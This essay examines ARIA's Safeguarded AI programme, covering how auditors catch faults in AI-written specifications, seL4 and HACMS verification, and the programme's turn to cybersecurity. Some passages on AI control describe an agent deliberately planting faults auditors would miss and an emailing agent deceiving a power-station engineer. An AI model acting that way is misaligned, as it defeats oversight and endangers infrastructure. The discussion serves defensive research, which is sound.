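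Another tool would reveal hidden assumptions. Proof software can list every assumption a proof uses and check whether the proof still works without each one. Suppose the monitor records the temperature every 30 minutes, and the model assumes that a box that was cool at two successive readings stayed cool between them. The list would include this assumption, and the pharmacist could ask whether anybody opens the boxes. The list would not include anything missing from the model. For example, some vaccines also spoil if they freeze, but the list would not mention freezing if the model had no term for it.

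Finally, she could look at *provenance*, the record of who wrote or changed each part and why. The record would be most useful after she had found the mistake, because she could look up everything else the same agent had written from the same manual. It would also show whether a person had approved the rule, but approval shows that somebody looked at the rule, which is weaker evidence than a test.

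All five depend on how much detail the pharmacist sees. In ARIA's interview with HASH, Vilkinsons says that the hard part of designing an interface is finding the right level of abstraction, because users with different needs and skills have to see different amounts of detail. Morinan wants non-technical people to get something done without facing "a thousand knobs and checkboxes". Hiding detail is sensible for users but risky for auditors, because a view simple enough for the pharmacist to read in an afternoon may leave out the branch that contains the mistake.

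### What exists by late 2026

In February 2025 ARIA offered £14.2 million for teams to build the interfaces and the software behind them. The interface projects were to last 30 months, with a decision after the first 12 on whether each should continue. Several pieces of software now exist.

People can draw and run models in CatColab and in Petrinaut, HASH's browser-based Petri-net editor and simulator. CatColab's users can also search a diagram for feedback loops, and the Topos Institute gives the example of a model of an emissions cap-and-trade scheme. An auditor could use this search to find unintended loops. Simulation in CatColab is still developing. In July 2026, *More Flexible Interfaces for Specifying Simulations of Systems in CatColab* (Cuffaro, 2026) presented work on connecting CatColab to Decapodes, a program for simulating several kinds of physics together.

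HASH has released a database called hgres, which records where each piece of data came from and how it changed over time. HASH also maintains SemType, a public register of data types that people and AI agents can share, so that two programs that exchange a temperature, for example, can use the same definition of it.

HASH points to *Brunch* as a program for working out specifications with people. An AI system interviews the user about a rough idea, covering grounding, design, requirements and acceptance criteria, and turns the answers into a structured specification. The project's notes, as copied in ecosyste.ms' *Brunch*, a page in an index of open-source software, described the program as "immature" in May 2026 and included a request to use it only for experiments.

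Neither HASH nor the Topos Institute seems to have published a test of how many faults people find with these tools. ARIA did not ask for one in its 2025 call. It judges the interface work by reviews from the programme's other funded teams, who rate how relevant and useful the features are and how well they perform. These reviews can show that a tool is convenient, but not that it helps people catch mistakes. A clear, attractive display might make people more confident in a faulty model. Researchers could run a better test at little cost by planting known faults in a model, giving it to auditors with and without a tool, and counting how many faults each group finds.

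### How often people notice a wrong specification

The best available evidence comes from software. Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, argues in *Intent Formalization* (2026) that the main difficulty with AI-written code is now checking the specifications, because only the user can say whether a specification is right. Ammann lists the article as reading for the second thesis.

One of his examples is a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification requires every element of the result to be in both lists, and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers rated it "strong". Each line is correct, but a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy the specification, because nothing requires the common elements to be in the result.

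An automatic test found the fault. It starts from a known correct example, in which the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4 should give 2, 3. A good specification accepts this answer and rejects altered versions of it, but the faulty one also accepts an empty list as the answer. Lahiri reports that, across the whole evaluation, such tests found five errors that the experts had missed. The experts had labelled three specifications wrongly, and two others contained contradictions from copying errors. These cases don't show how often experts make such mistakes, but they show that experts can miss faults in specifications only two or three lines long.

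Lahiri also describes a study of TiCoder, a program that searches for disagreements, as in the vaccine example. It has a language model write several versions of a program, finds inputs on which they give different results, and asks the user which result is right. For the common elements of 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3, for example, it might ask whether the answer should contain 2 twice. If the user says no, TiCoder discards every version that keeps duplicates. In the study, 15 professional developers correctly judged 40 per cent of AI-written code without TiCoder and 84 per cent with it, and they found the work less mentally demanding with it.

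The improvement is large, and it suggests that people judge concrete cases better than abstract descriptions. But the study was small and used short benchmark problems, and the developers still misjudged 16 per cent of the code with TiCoder's help. A world model for a hospital's supply chain would be far larger, and fewer questions about it would have obvious answers. Lahiri calls the design of richer interactions between people and AI systems over specifications largely unexplored.

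Most of the experiments date from 2024 or earlier. Today's agents surely make fewer mistakes than GPT-4 did, but there is less reason to think that human reviewers have improved. Reviewers may even catch a smaller share of mistakes if those mistakes become rarer and subtler, since people who have read a hundred correct definitions tend to read the next one less carefully.

Lahiri's test could be adapted to world models, with recorded histories in place of correct answers. A model should allow every history that really happened. If a city's cameras have recorded a pedestrian running at 5 metres a second, the car model with its limit of 3 fails, and nobody has to read the model to find that out. A useful model should also reject altered histories that are impossible, such as a box of vaccine that warms from 5 to 40 degrees in one second. A model that allows such histories may still be true,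 but its bounds may be too loose to be useful. The method's main limit is that it covers only recorded events, and the most dangerous events may never have happened.

### How many faults get through

Suppose agents write 200 definitions for a model and 10 are faulty. A reviewer who catches 90 per cent of faults misses one on average, and the chance of missing at least one is about 65 per cent. If a second, equally good reviewer misses faults independently of the first, each fault has a 1 per cent chance of getting past both. Together they miss 0.1 faults on average, and the chance that any remain falls to just under 10 per cent.

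Two reviewers' mistakes are seldom independent, because the reviewers may have had the same training, worked from the same summary or trusted the same misleading name. Suppose that one fault in twenty is of a kind no reviewer will notice, and that reviewers miss other faults only through ordinary lapses. If each reviewer still misses 10 per cent of all faults, they must miss about 5.3 per cent of the noticeable ones. The table gives the average number of faults left among the 200 definitions.

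| Reviewers | Faults left if reviewers are independent | Faults left if no reviewer notices one fault in twenty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 10 | Practically none | 0.50 |

The second reviewer still removes about half of the remaining faults, but further reviewers remove very few. A different kind of check would help more than a third reviewer. Engineers could test the model against recorded histories, or ask someone from another profession to read it. ARIA's independent attack team in cybersecurity follows the same principle. An AI reviewer adds little if it is a copy of the AI that wrote the definitions, because it will probably misread the manual in the same way.

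The 90 per cent figure is an assumption and may be generous. The developers in the TiCoder study judged code rather than models, and their scores include correct approvals, so the scores are only a rough guide to how many faults people catch. If reviewers caught 40 per cent of the faults, one reviewer would leave 6 of the 10, and two independent reviewers would leave 3.6. At 84 per cent, one would leave 1.6 and two would leave about 0.26.

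Larger models are also harder to audit. At ten minutes each, 200 definitions take a reviewer about 33 hours. A model with 20,000 definitions would take about two years of full-time work, and at the original rates one reviewer would miss 100 faults. Software engineers can reduce the reading by checking a few general rules. According to Lahiri, a single well-chosen rule about a whole data structure can replace hundreds of rules about individual functions. A supply-chain model could require every vial to be in stock, in transit, used or destroyed, and a checker could confirm that all the detailed steps obey this rule. The check would catch a step that loses vials, but not one that counts a spoiled vial as usable.

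These calculations assume that faults are accidental. Ammann writes that the programme expects to benefit from AI agents without trusting them blindly, but that the benefit depends on how aligned and reliable they are. She leaves open whether people should assume that the leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. An agent that meant to mislead its auditors would choose faults they were unlikely to notice, so their record of catching 90 per cent of accidental faults would not show how likely they were to catch a deliberate one.

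### Readable terms that mislead

Dalrymple acknowledged in a footnote to the first thesis that people can misjudge even a fully transparent model. He wrote that a model of something like crime can encode bias in both its parameters and its overall structure, in ways that are hard to notice. He therefore wanted applications that either avoided systemic bias or came with a plan to deal with it.

Suppose a city has two districts with 100 burglaries a month each. The police patrol the first twice as heavily, so they record 40 burglaries there and 20 in the second. An agent writes a model that defines a district's "burglary rate" as the number of burglaries recorded there each month, and a planning system assigns patrols in proportion to it. The first district keeps two-thirds of the patrols, the police go on recording twice as many burglaries there, and the model's predictions come true every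 month. An auditor would find the definition clear and mathematically correct, and a run-time monitor would detect no conflict with the data. The mistake is treating recorded burglaries as all burglaries. Asking residents of both districts whether their homes had been broken into would expose it.

A familiar name makes such mistakes easier to miss. An auditor who sees "burglary rate" already knows what it ought to mean, and may only glance at the definition. One defence would be for the software to replace the name with a neutral label, show the auditor the definition, and ask what it measures. An answer such as "how many burglaries the police write down" would show that the definition leaves out burglaries the police don't record.

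Concrete cases may work even better, as the TiCoder study suggests. A tool could describe a burglary that the victim never reported and ask whether the model should count it. This would work for any term if somebody can describe a borderline case and the auditor knows the field. It would have helped the officials in the earlier epidemic example only if somebody had thought to ask about people who never take a test. An agent could generate thousands of such questions, but an auditor has time for perhaps a few dozen, so the agent's choice of questions would largely determine which mistakes the auditor could find.

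## Whether well-understood domains avoid the problem

Supporters of the programme argue that matching a model to the world is manageable in domains where the science is settled and in domains that people designed themselves. Auditors have fewer doubts about a model when engineers built the thing it describes. For example, nobody has to investigate what a lock program does with a wrong password, because a programmer wrote the rule.

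In her 2025 reply to critics, Ammann named electricity grids, supply chains and research processes as good candidates. She ruled out chatbots, and also problems that depend on what individual people do, unless the group is so large that their differences average out.

Averaging is one reason grids are on her list. Suppose each of a million households has a 2 per cent chance of running a 2-kilowatt kettle at a given moment. Nobody can predict when one household will boil its kettle, but if households act independently, their total demand will almost always be within 3 per cent of 40 megawatts. Averaging fails when something makes people act together. If a fifth of the households boil a kettle at once during half-time in a football final, demand reaches 400 megawatts. A sound model must either include the football calendar or give a range of demand wide enough to cover such surges.

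Her other two examples seem weaker. The planners HASH interviewed kept many of their rules in their heads, and one planner's decision to bend a rule for an important hospital doesn't average out. Research is even harder, because small teams do it and nobody knows the result in advance. The second thesis lists "R&D planning and roadmapping" among possible applications, so she may have meant the scheduling rather than the discoveries.

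### Settled physics with uncertain numbers

A simplified grid shows how much settled science helps. Britain's grid runs at 50 hertz (cycles a second). When a power station fails, the remaining generators slow down and the frequency falls until other sources replace the lost power. At first it falls at this rate, in hertz per second:

rate of fall = 50 × P ÷ (2 × E)

Here P is the lost power in megawatts, and E is the energy stored in the spinning generators, in megawatt-seconds. Engineers do not dispute the equation.

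Suppose the specification says that the frequency must never fall below 49.5 hertz, and that batteries replace all the lost power after 2.5 seconds. If P is 1,000 and E is 150,000, the frequency falls by 0.17 hertz a second, for a total of about 0.42 hertz, and the system meets the specification. On a windy night, when many steam-driven generators are off, E might be only 100,000. The frequency then falls by 0.25 hertz a second and drops below the limit after two seconds. The equation is right in both cases, but a proof that assumes E is 150,000 doesn't cover the windy night.

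The engineers can allow E to be anywhere between 100,000 and 150,000 and require the batteries to respond within two seconds. This range makes the proof apply much more widely and shortens the allowed response time by only half a second. The case counts against the view that every sound bound is too loose to be useful.

The lost power is harder to bound because some small solar installations switch themselves off when the frequency falls quickly, which adds to the loss. If another 500 megawatts disappeared at once in the windy-night case, the frequency would fall by 0.75 hertz in two seconds. The size of this extra loss depends on settings that installers chose on thousands of rooftops, and the grid's operator may not know them. The physics settles the form of the equation, but people still have to measure its inputs.

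### Why cybersecurity came first

In his November 2025 interview with ARIA, Dalrymple gave two reasons for the turn to information technology. AI was changing society sooner than he had expected, so the programme needed results sooner, and engineers get feedback much faster on software than on physical systems. He also wanted tools for overseeing AI systems that carry out long research tasks by themselves, and the same work could provide them.

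His leading candidate for a proof point was a formally verified firewall to secure point-to-point connections across the open internet. A firewall is a program or device that controls which messages pass between networks. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use the internet for connections that once had their own wires, which gives attackers a way in.

Ammann's cybersecurity call explains why this domain should suit formal proof. It defines "pure cyber" as operations that work by sending bits through wires, and describes the possible points of attack as bounded and "in principle, fully characterisable". An attacker can send any message, and there are far more possible 1,500-byte messages than atoms in the observable universe. A proof can cover them all, so the modellers don't need a theory of what attackers want.

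A firewall can also allow for every possible message with little loss, because it can drop anything it doesn't recognise, whereas a grid operator has to deal with the extra demand on a cold evening.

The call leaves out attacks that rely on tricking staff, mistakes in setting up a system, tampering by suppliers, or leaks through physical effects. It estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect proofs for all the world's software would leave the other 60 to 70 per cent untouched. Attackers who found one route closed would presumably use the others more.

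The first example target in the call is similar to Dalrymple's firewall. It is the control software for a private network built on WireGuard, a widely used system for encrypted connections. A proof would show that only authorised devices can find and reach one another. But the issuing of identities is a trusted input, so if a clerk gives a contractor's credentials to an impostor, the impostor's laptop counts as an authorised device. The proof would still be correct, and the network would connect the laptop as specified.

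Nobody seems to have published a finished firewall from the programme. In December, Ammann's programme page still did not list the funded teams. If the first teams started on 1 September, as scheduled in the call, their first eight-week cycle ended in late October, but there is no public report of how well their software withstood attacks by the red team hired to test it. ARIA requires the teams to publish their specifications and proofs, so outsiders should eventually be able to check what each team assumed.

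### The helicopter that hackers could not take over

The best evidence for the claim comes from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran from 2012 to 2017. ARIA later chose the programme's director, Kathleen Fisher, as its chief executive. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes what happened when professional hackers attacked the programme's vehicles. It is an insider account, but the test design was demanding.

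The red team had six weeks with an ordinary hobby quadcopter, its documents and its source code. They learned to take it over in flight by making it ignore its operator and crashing the operator's computer. The researchers then replaced most of its software with about 80,000 lines of code, written in ways that rule out common kinds of bug. They proved that the new software never reads or writes outside its proper memory and drops every message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials. The red team had another six weeks and could not break in.

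For the next test, the researchers added an ordinary Linux system to run a camera and isolated it from the critical software with seL4, a verified operating system core (or *kernel*). This time the red team began with full control of the Linux side. They destroyed the camera program while the quadcopter was flying, but could not disturb its flight.

The team modified Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter, in a similar way. According to DARPA (2025), the red team attacked it in flight with two test pilots on board at the end of the programme, and failed. In 2021 DARPA took the quadcopter to the hacker conference DEF CON and invited people to attack it. Gernot Heiser (2021), whose group in Sydney works on seL4, reported that they failed too.

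These results are strong, but the researchers limited their scope in ways that matter for world models. Attackers had no physical access in the early tests, and the researchers assumed the hardware was correct. The proof about messages covered only those that arrived, because an attacker with a radio can always jam the signal.

The last phase added a *geofence*, a verified program that stops the helicopter from leaving a set area. It worked even when a dishonest maintenance worker had loaded hostile software. However, a geofence can act only on the position that the helicopter calculates. If someone broadcast false satellite signals, the helicopter could leave the area while its calculated position stayed inside, unless another sensor revealed the difference. This attack would not depend on any error in the code.

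### What the seL4 proof takes for granted

The seL4 proof establishes that the kernel's C code does what a formal specification requires. It is 480,000 lines long, according to Fisher and colleagues. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions under which the proof holds.

| Part of the system | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|
| Hand-written machine instructions | About 340 lines on Arm processors, which people have reviewed |
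| Processor | It behaves as the formal model predicts, nobody has tampered with it, and it stays within its operating conditions |
| Caches and address translation | The hand-written instructions manage them correctly, so that they don't change the kernel's behaviour |
| Start-up code | About 1,200 lines that bring the kernel into its first valid state |
| Memory during kernel operation | The developers identified every condition needed for memory to behave normally |
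| Devices that write directly to memory | None of them overwrites the kernel |
| Secrecy | Information leaks only through channels in the model, which omits timing |
| Compiler | Nothing on some processors, where a tool checks the compiler's output against the C code |

The developers used to assume that the compiler was correct, but further proofs removed the need for that assumption. They think the other assumptions about code could in theory be removed in the same way, but say that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain and can be tested only by other methods. Heiser (2026) adds that the verification currently applies only when the kernel runs on a single processor core, although most modern chips have several.

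One assumption in the table has failed. According to the 2026 release notes for seL4 16.0.0, a program could keep its permission for a page of memory after the kernel had withdrawn that page from use. If the program then asked for cache maintenance on the page (roughly, tidying up the processor's temporary copies of it), the kernel didn't check whether the page was still there, and the whole system could crash. The fault also affected verified versions, because the proof assumes cache maintenance works correctly.

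The attacker could stop the machine but, as far as the notes describe, not take control of it. Stopping it might still be dangerous in an aircraft that relied on the kernel. seL4 (2024) describes an earlier crash that affected only an unverified version for multi-core virtual machines. Both faults lay outside the proof, so the list of assumptions is a good guide to where the remaining faults are.

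CompCert, a verified compiler, has a similar record. In 2011 John Regehr, who studies programming languages, reported that random tests had found 325 bugs in C compilers. The bugs in CompCert were in a part not yet verified and in the model of the hardware, both places where the formal work met something outside it. Six years of computing time turned up no wrong code in the verified middle of the compiler, while every other compiler he tested had bugs in that part.

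The hardest assumption to remove is about timing. Programs on the same chip share caches, so one program can learn another's secrets by measuring how long its own work takes. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) explains that earlier tests of Arm processors and of x86, the family used in most PCs, found many shared components that software could not clear, so there were some leaks that no kernel could close.

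Sison's group responded by working with researchers at ETH Zürich on an open-source processor that includes the missing instruction, so the real chip can now satisfy the model's conditions. Man-made systems have a large advantage here, because engineers can correct either the model or the machine when the two disagree, whereas epidemiologists can only correct the model.

Even a machine can be opaque to people who didn't build it. The seL4 developers once calculated the longest time that any kernel operation could take, which matters for a brake or an autopilot. Heiser reports that the analysis went out of date after Arm stopped publishing how long its instructions take. Arm's engineers presumably still had the figures, but everyone else had to measure the timing of new Arm chips. The seL4 group has since redone the analysis for open-source processors.

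Sison also says that what programmers would expect from reading the seL4 kernel's manual is "not quite yet what's been proved". For example, a program can ask the kernel to make it wait for a signal from another program. The manual describes in English what should happen when the signal comes, but the existing proofs don't establish that the formal specification has this effect. Proofs for some of these cases are nearly complete. The gap between the manual and the proofs has lasted for years in one of the most carefully verified programs in the world, which suggests that good specifications are hard to write even for systems that people designed entirely themselves.

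### Software and a grid, term by term

The table compares the terms in a model of a verified kernel or firewall with those in a model of a grid.

| Term | Kernel or firewall | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| State | Bits, whose meaning the designers fixed | Voltages, flows and frequency, which sensors measure with some error |
| Rules of change | The processor's instruction set, fixed by design, though a chip may depart from it | Physical laws, with coefficients that engineers measure |
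| Starting point | Set by start-up code | Estimated from readings |
| Inputs | Every possible message | Weather, demand and breakdowns, within an estimated range |
| List of parts | The source code and a known processor | Equipment with many owners, some of it unrecorded |
| Ageing | None in the code, some in the chip | Continuous, so engineers must repeat their measurements |
| Time | Omitted, or taken from the chip maker's figures | Measured for each generator, battery and switch |
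| Words in the specification | "Authorised device", which depends on an office's records | "Blackout", which depends on an agreed threshold |

Design fixes most of the terms in the first column, and the exceptions are the ones that caused trouble for seL4. The last row is different, because even a perfect chip would not guarantee that the office had given a credential to the right person. In the grid column, design fixes the controller's program and the settings of equipment the operator owns, but most of the rest has to come from measurement.

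The difference also affects how long a check stays useful. An engineer who verifies a program has verified every exact copy of it, and the copies don't wear out. But an engineer who measures one transmission line can't infer much about another of a different age, and even the same line can safely carry less power on a hot day than on a cold one.

### The application projects from before the pivot

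The programme was meant to test the claim about grids and other physical systems directly. In its original call for application teams, ARIA covered energy, transport, telecommunications and healthcare, and promised a proof of concept that would encourage others to repeat the work elsewhere. According to Ammann's programme page, the teams were to lay the groundwork for products that used the programme's gatekeeper AI.

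After ARIA cancelled the machine-learning work, the teams were planning uses for a system the programme would no longer build. Apart from HASH's supply-chain work, they have left little public evidence to judge. None seems to have published a proof about a working grid, telephone network or clinical trial, or a comparison of a sound model with measurements from one.

The case for grids therefore rests on general arguments, such as the frequency calculation, and on ordinary control engineering, which has long kept grids running without formal proofs about AI.

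In the second thesis, Ammann puts software first, then code verified against models of hardware, then physical applications. She leaves open whether progress will justify another call for applications in 2027. The programme ends that year, so a new team modelling a real grid would have very little time to compare its model with the grid's behaviour.

### Whether these were ever the dangerous problems

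Hatfield-Dodds complained in 2025 that advocates of the approach retreat to closed, well-understood domains when asked whether it is feasible, and talk about the dangers of advanced AI when asked why it matters, though he conceded that different advocates often make the two arguments. His complaint still fits the programme's history quite well. The first thesis promised a way to let powerful AI act in the world under proof, and the remaining money is going to software that would be worth verifying even if nobody were worried about AI taking control.

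Ammann answers that protecting infrastructure matters in itself, and matters more as AI systems learn to attack it. Her cybersecurity call cites vulnerabilities found by two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 in Firefox in two weeks, and Claude Mythos Preview found one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, she argues that finding and fixing bugs one at a time can't restore the balance between attackers and defenders. Attackers can use a new bug immediately, whereas a water company may have to wait for a maintenance window to install the fix.

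This is a good reason to pay for verified software, but it doesn't show that the programme has found a general way to make AI safe. Ammann has never claimed that the approach would deal with every danger from AI.

Two of the targets in her call come closer to the original problem. One is a system that runs each AI agent in its own compartment, with explicit permissions for the files, tools and network addresses it may use. Its designers would assume that the agent may turn hostile, and prove that it still can't exceed its permissions. The other is a proof that every output of an AI system passes through a fixed series of checks before it has any effect. The models in both cases describe man-made software, so their terms should match it about as well as seL4's do.

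These proofs would limit the routes by which an AI system can act, but they would not cover the effects of what it does through permitted routes. According to the call, the second proof would establish that every output is checked, but not that the checks are correct. Suppose an agent with permission to send email writes a persuasive lie to an engineer at a power station. The message passes through every filter in the right order, the proof holds, and the engineer opens a valve. Ruling this out would require a filter that recognises persuasive lies, which would depend on the human terms that Ammann excluded from the approach.

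The verified software could still prevent a great deal of harm. If the hardware behaves as the proof requires, an agent confined to email can't copy itself to another machine or directly alter the power station's controls. A person also has to act on its message, which gives someone a chance to notice a problem.

The cybersecurity sprints may soon give better evidence about software. HACMS's red teams had six weeks for each attack. ARIA's will have one week in each cycle, but they can watch the defenders' work during the six weeks of building, and ARIA expects them to use AI. If a verified component survived several cycles, that would be good evidence that people can model a man-made system accurately enough to protect it from modern attacks. Successful attacks would also be informative, because the reports should show whether the attackers found a fault in the proof checker, the specification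 or an assumption about the machine.
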